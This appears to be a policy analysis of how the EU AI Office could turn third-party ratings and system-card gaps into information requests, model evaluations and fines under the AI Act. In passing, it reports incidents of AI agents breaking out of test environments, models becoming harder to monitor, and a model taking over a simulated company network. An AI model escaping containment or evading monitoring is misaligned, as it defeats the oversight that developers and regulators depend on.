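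Raters can also have ties to the companies they assess. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked it third of twelve. Kevin Klyman, a leader of the Stanford index, started working at Google in October 2025. His colleague Rishi Bommasani helped write the Code of Practice, so he may have an interest in showing that it works. The raters disclosed all three ties. Wan and colleagues add that Klyman left the project before he joined Google and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

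None of this shows that the ratings were biased. Money could create a stronger conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it did so for credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. A rater that sells advice or testing to AI companies would have a similar conflict.

#### No power to demand records

Third parties that rate disclosures cannot make a company answer their questions. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. Anthropic replied to 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose information on 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk that figures on computing would help competitors reconstruct its methods. The raters could record these refusals but could not test the reasons.

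### Compliance reviews with access to internal records

A third party can produce much stronger evidence if the company gives it access to internal records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) discusses reviews in which an independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. The reviewer might read test logs and the minutes of release decisions, interview staff, and compare what happened with what the framework requires.

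A framework may require managers to consider a model's results on a biological weapons test before they approve its release. The system card may include both the results and the decision without showing which came first. A reviewer with dated records could quickly establish the order, and could also check whether the company ran the test several times and published only the best result.

Outside reviews of a company's published reasoning are also useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. It criticises Anthropic's use of a survey, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thinks the argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it can do all of it. These objections concern the quality of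 the argument, and they could be valid even if a company followed every step of its framework.

Homewood and colleagues write that compliance reviews create information security risks, cost money and may damage a company's reputation. A company that chooses and pays its reviewer may also prefer a lenient one. The company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that the reviewer will publish its conclusion, whatever it is.

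A review is also only as demanding as the company framework it uses as a standard. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Even a strict framework is the company's own standard, so a finding that the company followed it would not establish whether it met Article 55.

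Such findings have a more direct legal use in California. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

Voluntary reviews may become more common. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's framework includes commitments to third-party audits. The value of such an audit to a regulator would depend on which records the auditor could see, who selected them, and whether the published conclusion covered the whole framework.

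### What a regulator needs from a classification

A regulator can do little with a score alone, because it would have to repeat the reading of the disclosure to find out what the score means. Third parties can make their work usable in six ways.

One practice is to cite the passage behind every answer. Stelling and colleagues publish quotations and reasons for all 780 of their scores. For each question, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which accompanies the transparency index, gives the disclosure, a link to the source, the score and the reason for it.

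The codebook, including the weights, also has to be public. The definitions in the AI Safety Index help readers understand what the experts considered, but outsiders cannot recalculate the grades because each expert weighted the indicators privately.

Raters should declare their interests next to the affected results. SaferAI does this in a footnote to its overall results, so readers who see G42's rank can also see the reason to treat it with caution. A complete declaration would cover funding, paid work for rated companies, recent and future jobs, and any role in writing the rules used for the rating.

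Error rates are the weakest point in current practice. Two members of the Stanford team independently scored each of 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them (a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.75). They settled the other 138, about 11 per company, by discussion. A lead of one or two points in the final index could therefore depend on how they resolved a few borderline cases. At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion and others then reviewed the scores, which can catch mistakes but does not show how often independent scorers would agree.

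Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human readers. Their majority vote among three language models offers some protection against errors, but how much depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model were wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others, two or more would be wrong on the same item 2.8% of the time. If all three misread the same passages, the majority would still be wrong on 10% of items. They also do not explain what happens when the three models choose three different labels.

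An experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests how people and software could share the work. The researchers and an AI agent both searched for information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found more on 13 questions per company, and the researchers found more on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked convincing, so experts still had to check what it found.

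Companies need a right of reply because raters miss things. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 answers each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points, from about 31 to 41. A company might also use its reply to argue for a generous interpretation. If raters publish the first score, the final score and the new evidence, an official can tell whether the score changed because the company supplied a missing document or only because it persuaded the raters.

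Finally, each rating needs a date and a list of the document versions it is based on. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not cover the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. An official who cited that score for the current policy would be wrong, even if SaferAI had scored the old policy accurately.

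## How a reading of documents enters a Commission proceeding

An official can use a rating to decide which passages to read first, but the Commission needs its own evidence before it can fine a provider or order it to make changes. Articles 89 to 93 of the AI Act set out how the Commission gathers that evidence and what it can then demand, and Article 101 covers fines.

| Step | Provision | What a reading of public documents can add |
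|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Article 89 | A gap or contradiction worth asking about |
| Request for information | Article 91 | The exact claim, and the record that should lie behind it |
| Structured dialogue (optional) | Articles 91, 92 and 93 | An agenda |
| Commission evaluation | Article 92 | A comparison between the provider's reply and its public statements |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Little, apart from the provider's own promises |
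| Preliminary findings and fine | Article 101 | Dated statements by the provider, alongside other evidence |

The Commission can fine a provider without testing the model, but it must first send preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to answer.

The amendments of July 2026 do not seem to have changed this sequence. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines, dates from twelve days after the amendments and still uses the original numbers for Articles 89(2), 93(3) and 101.

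### Requests and dialogues

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, identify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

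The Commission can request information without suspecting an infringement, but a documented gap helps it state a clear purpose for the request. In a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a decision demanding information from the cement producer HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. If the Commission quotes a passage from a system card and names the missing record, its request is much less open to that objection.

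The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a request for information, asks for access to the model or demands corrective measures. Article 92(7) lists internal testing, safeguards and other risk procedures as subjects for a dialogue held before a request for access. The provider's engineers can explain which records exist and what the company calls them, so the AI Office can ask for the right ones. A written request should normally follow, because it produces a dated answer that the Commission can later compare with other evidence.

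### The requests of August 2026

Sources disagree about when the Commission first requested information under Article 91. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also places them in that week. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Her post may explain the confusion, since 29 August was a Saturday.

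The spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright group alone is therefore probably the total for both groups. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not published a list.

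The safety questions covered model security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that, on security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on conducting external evaluations. A provider that received this guidance will find it hard to claim later that it did not know what the AI Office expected.

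#### What "simple" means

Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company must answer a request made by formal decision but may leave a simple request unanswered. If it does answer a simple request, the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes the same distinction for requests about AI systems under Article 75, but not for requests about models.

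Article 91 provides only for mandatory requests. The provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying that requests "will become mandatory" from August 2026, and dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes those sent to Chinese companies as binding. However, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by decision, and that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public.

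The text of the Act suggests that a company must reply, whatever the letter is called. But a company fined for not replying could reasonably argue that the word "simple" was misleading. The Commission could avoid that dispute by repeating the questions in a formal decision before imposing a fine.

#### What has happened since

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests |
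| 9 October | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 24 November | The Commission receives the two companies' replies, according to KultureGeek |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are planned |

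Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents before the requests, but Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office judged the documents insufficient. The November questions concerned the break-ins during security tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

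Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not provide an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Her account confirms that the AI Office received incident reports but does not establish when it received them.

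Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* relies on anonymous sources, who said the Commission might open proceedings in December or wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said officials were assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

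Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable. A Commission official told Euronews, however, that it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) gives this argument some support because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use.

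Timing is also a difficulty, because the break-ins the companies disclosed in July happened when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company could argue that it cannot be punished for that period. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment for a model on the market that did not account for what the company had learned from the break-ins. A dated system card would help because it records what the company told the public about the risk at the time.

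### When the Commission may test a model

Article 92(1) gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the Member States.

| | Article 92(1)(a) | Article 92(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To assess whether the provider complies with the Act | To investigate systemic risks at Union level |
| Models | Any general-purpose model | Only models with systemic risk |
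| Condition | The information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient | No earlier request needed |
| Example of a question | Did the provider test its safeguards adequately? | Can this model take over a company's network? |

The AI Office must gather information under Article 91 before it can use the compliance route, so a gap in a system card is not enough by itself. The gap can justify a request for information, and if the reply leaves the question open, the reply can justify access to the model.

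A provider's reply can be honest and still insufficient. Suppose a provider claims that its filter blocks 95% of dangerous answers and sends complete records of the tests behind that figure. The records may prove that it ran the tests without showing whether the filter withstands a newer attack. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to show that the provider was at fault. But if the Office's question was vague, the provider can fairly object that the Office never asked for the missing information.

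The AI Office can investigate systemic risks without first showing that a developer's documents are insufficient. The Act allows such an investigation "in particular following a qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* presents that alert as the trigger, but the Act says "in particular", so the Office could also act on an incident report or an outside test, such as the British AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra could take over a simulated company network.

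#### What the Commission's testers can see

The implementing regulation allows access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Testers may also inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model. Access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is far more than most outside evaluators get.

The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which can matter as much as the type of access. Astra's runs in the British test often lasted more than a day, and a tester with a slow or unreliable connection might have to abandon a run that long. Providers must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

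The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of its testers' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the company could learn the test questions and train a later model on them, or adjust its safeguards during the test. However, without these logs, the provider could not search them for incidents afterwards, as Anthropic did when it discovered its July incidents in old transcripts. The Commission's testers would therefore need complete logs of their own in case a model escaped during the evaluation.

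etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by Heise, says that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself. Before its powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. For difficult evaluations, it will probably need outside help.

The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. Banning everyone with one would rule out many people with relevant experience, since developers have hired or worked with most of the best-known evaluators. The provider can object to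 an expert's appointment, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

### Corrective measures, preliminary findings and fines

Under Article 93, as adopted in 2024, the Commission may ask a provider to take measures to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. If an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission may ask for measures against that risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

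The paragraph on compliance measures does not mention Article 55. For measures to mitigate a systemic risk, the Act expressly requires an evaluation, so a Model Report alone would not be enough to justify them, even if it were very incomplete. The Act sets no such condition for fining a provider that breaches Article 55, so the Commission could base that fine on documents alone.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2024, it asked TikTok for the risk assessment of a new app feature that rewarded users for watching videos. Because TikTok did not supply it on time, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the feature. TikTok withdrew the feature, and in August the Commission made the withdrawal binding.

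In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning one that the available evidence supports at first sight. Documents could carry more weight here than at any later stage because there may be no time for a full evaluation, but a missing passage in a system card would still be weak support for such a drastic step.

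Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a response. The provider's written observations may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that serve only as evidence. Twenty-one days is short for a case built on years of test records, but the provider can ask for an extension.

The provider also gets access to the Commission's file, but only after it receives the findings. It can see every document the findings mention, with other parties' confidential material removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, on condition that they do not share the contents with the company. Access does not extend to the Commission's internal documents.

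The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts when the breach ends. Requests for information, requests for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings restart the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. For example, if a provider completed a missing risk assessment in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request in February 2032 would extend the deadline to February 2037, and later requests could extend it only to March 2037.

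### Which false statements carry a penalty

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Article 101 covers intentional and negligent conduct, so a company can be liable for a careless answer as well as a lie. The penalty for a false statement depends largely on where the company makes it.

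| False or misleading statement | Can the Commission fine it under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| In a reply to an Article 91 request | Yes, Article 101 names this expressly |
| In the public summary of training content | Yes, if the summary fails the duty in Article 53(1)(d) |
| In a Model Report | Unsettled, but the report may reveal a breach of Article 55 |
| In a system card | Probably not for the statement alone |

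The uncertainty comes from the wording of Article 101(1)(b), which covers a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second half does not specify who the information must be supplied to. The Commission could argue that it covers a false Model Report, which a signatory sends without waiting for a request. Extending it to a document written for the public would be much harder to justify, since the rest of the provision concerns dealings with the Commission. Other EU law may apply, such as the rules on misleading consumers, but national authorities usually enforce those rules.

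California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from misrepresenting their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. SB 53 also requires a transparency report, which developers can publish as part of a system card, so the card itself can create liability.

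A mistake in a system card, like OpenAI's faulty HealthBench scores for Astra, has no obvious consequence under the AI Act, and California's rule on catastrophic risk is unlikely to cover health scores. If OpenAI had negligently given the same scores to the AI Office in reply to a request, it could in principle be fined under the Act.

The AI Office can quote a passage from a system card and ask the provider to confirm in writing that the passage was correct and complete on a given date. If the provider confirms a false statement, Article 101 applies because the statement is now part of the provider's reply.

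A merger case shows how public information can later expose a false reply to the Commission. In 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp, which it was about to buy. Two years later, WhatsApp announced terms that allowed such matching. The Commission found that matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. It fined the company €110 million in 2017. Someone who keeps dated copies of system cards and can see a developer's earlier reply could spot a similar contradiction between that reply and a later card.

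### How outsiders' findings reach the AI Office

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, so a researcher who finds a gap in a system card cannot use this general tool to report it as such an infringement. The tool is based on Article 85, which gives any person or organisation a right to complain to the authorities that supervise AI systems. Separate rules cover model providers and give only downstream providers a right to complain.

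A downstream provider's complaint under Article 89(2) must give the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. A structured reading supplies much of this if it quotes the passages and explains its codes. A researcher could therefore work with a downstream provider that has its own reason to complain, such as missing information about the model's limitations. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without a fine.

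People with a professional connection to a provider can also submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. A whistleblower may know what a system card leaves out, such as a test that went badly. A public reading can help the AI Office understand why an internal document matters, and the document can provide evidence for what was previously only a suspicion.

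The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk although the Commission has not classified it that way. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. It can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Outsiders cannot issue an alert, but they can publish findings that panel members may use.

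The AI Office can act without any of these channels, since Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* lets it monitor compliance, including adherence to codes of practice. A published reading may be enough to prompt a question from the Office. Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press suggests that officials follow public sources.

Under the implementing regulation, people who volunteer documents for proceedings, including unpublished material, agree that the Commission may grant access to those documents through the file. They can ask the Commission to protect business secrets and other confidential information, but the provider's outside lawyers may still see the original documents.

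The Commission also has to record informal contacts carefully. In 2022, the EU's General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded meetings and calls with third parties. Notes of a conversation with an outside tester may matter to the provider's defence, even if the conversation seemed unimportant at the time.

### Who has to prove what

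The Court of Justice stated in *Baustahlgewebe* (1998) that the Commission must prove an infringement in competition cases. Any remaining doubt benefits the company. No court has yet ruled on a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, but the same rule will very likely apply because of the presumption of innocence.

The AI Act's duties nevertheless make some cases easier to prove. Article 55 requires providers to document their adversarial testing, so if a provider cannot produce a record of it, the Commission need not prove that the model is dangerous. A provider that does not follow the Code must also show that it complies by other adequate means. In each case, the company must produce evidence, but the Commission still has to prove the infringement before it can impose a fine.

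A DSA case shows how missing data can count against a company. The online retailer Zalando argued that only about 30 million of its more than 83 million users counted towards the threshold for the strictest rules, because the others had not seen information from outside sellers. In 2025, the General Court held that the Commission could count all of them because Zalando could not tell the two groups apart. A model provider with no record of which safeguards were active in a test could face a similar problem, although Zalando's case concerned its classification, not a fine.

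EU courts do not rank evidence by type. In *Cimenteries CBR* (2000), a case about a cement cartel, the judges considered who had written a document, in what circumstances, for whom, and whether it appeared reliable. By these criteria, an engineer's same-day report of a failed test would usually be stronger evidence than a system card the company edited for the public.

A company's admissions are an exception, because the judges in *JFE Engineering* (2004) treated statements against a company's interest as particularly reliable. Anthropic's admission that its log review could have found the July break-ins sooner would therefore carry more weight than its earlier assurance that alignment risk was "very low". The assurance would still be good evidence of what Anthropic had claimed and when.

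The Commission can also combine weak pieces of evidence. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), the Court of Justice accepted that several coincidences, taken together, can prove an infringement if there is no other plausible explanation. An omission from a system card often has other plausible explanations, but it is stronger evidence if an internal message records a bad result and someone asks in a later email for that result to be left out.

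The Commission's own tests must also withstand review in court. In 2009, the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly based on an economic test of whether an equally efficient competitor could match Intel's rebates. The General Court found errors in that analysis and annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2024. A court could reject an evaluation of an AI model for similar reasons if the test harness was faulty or the evaluation used too few runs.

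The Commission can prove some infringements without confidential evidence. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly for a deceptive verification badge and an inadequate public database of advertisements, both of which people outside the company could see. The closest equivalent for a model provider is failing to publish a training summary.

### From a coded gap to a request

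For example, in the reading above, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra was coded "not mentioned" on the question about a capability test specific to chemical weapons. OpenAI relied on its biological tests for both biological and chemical risk, so a reader cannot tell what evidence it had that Astra was below the Critical level for chemical weapons.

The AI Office would first check the Model Report, which may already contain the answer. If it did not, a request could look like this:

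| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91(1) of the AI Act |
| Purpose | To assess whether OpenAI evaluated and mitigated the risk that GPT-6 Astra helps people make chemical weapons, as Article 55(1)(a) and (b) require |
| Passage | The section on biological and chemical capabilities in the system card, as revised on 29 September 2026 |
| Question 1 | Which tests of chemical weapons capability did OpenAI or anyone working with it run on Astra before 3 September 2026? For each, give the date, model version, active safeguards, number of runs and score |
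| Question 2 | For each test, supply the original plan, the result for every question and a list of all runs, from which the AI Office will choose 50 transcripts at random |
| Question 3 | If there were no such tests, supply any document from before 3 September in which OpenAI decided to rely on biological tests instead |
| Deadline | 15 working days |
| Fines | Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |

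The date in the questions is the day OpenAI published the card, so the company cannot answer with a test it ran, or reasons it wrote down, after the AI Office took an interest. The phrase "anyone working with it" covers contractors.

In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot force a company to give answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. It can demand facts and existing documents, even if they turn out to be incriminating. The request therefore does not include a question about why OpenAI "failed" to test for chemical weapons. "Please describe your approach to chemical risk" would avoid forcing an admission, but OpenAI could answer with a few paragraphs copied from the card.

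| Reply | Possible next step |
|---|---|
| Full records of chemical tests | Assess their quality. The gap was only in the public card |
| No tests, but a reasoned decision from before release | Ask experts whether biological tests were an adequate substitute |
| No tests and no record of a decision | Consider preliminary findings under Article 55 |
| A general description of OpenAI's approach | Repeat the questions in a formal decision, or seek access under Article 92(1)(a) |

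If the AI Office obtained access, its experts could run a chemical test on a version of Astra with few safeguards. The test could show what the model can do, but not whether OpenAI had checked this before releasing it, so the Office would still need the company's dated records.
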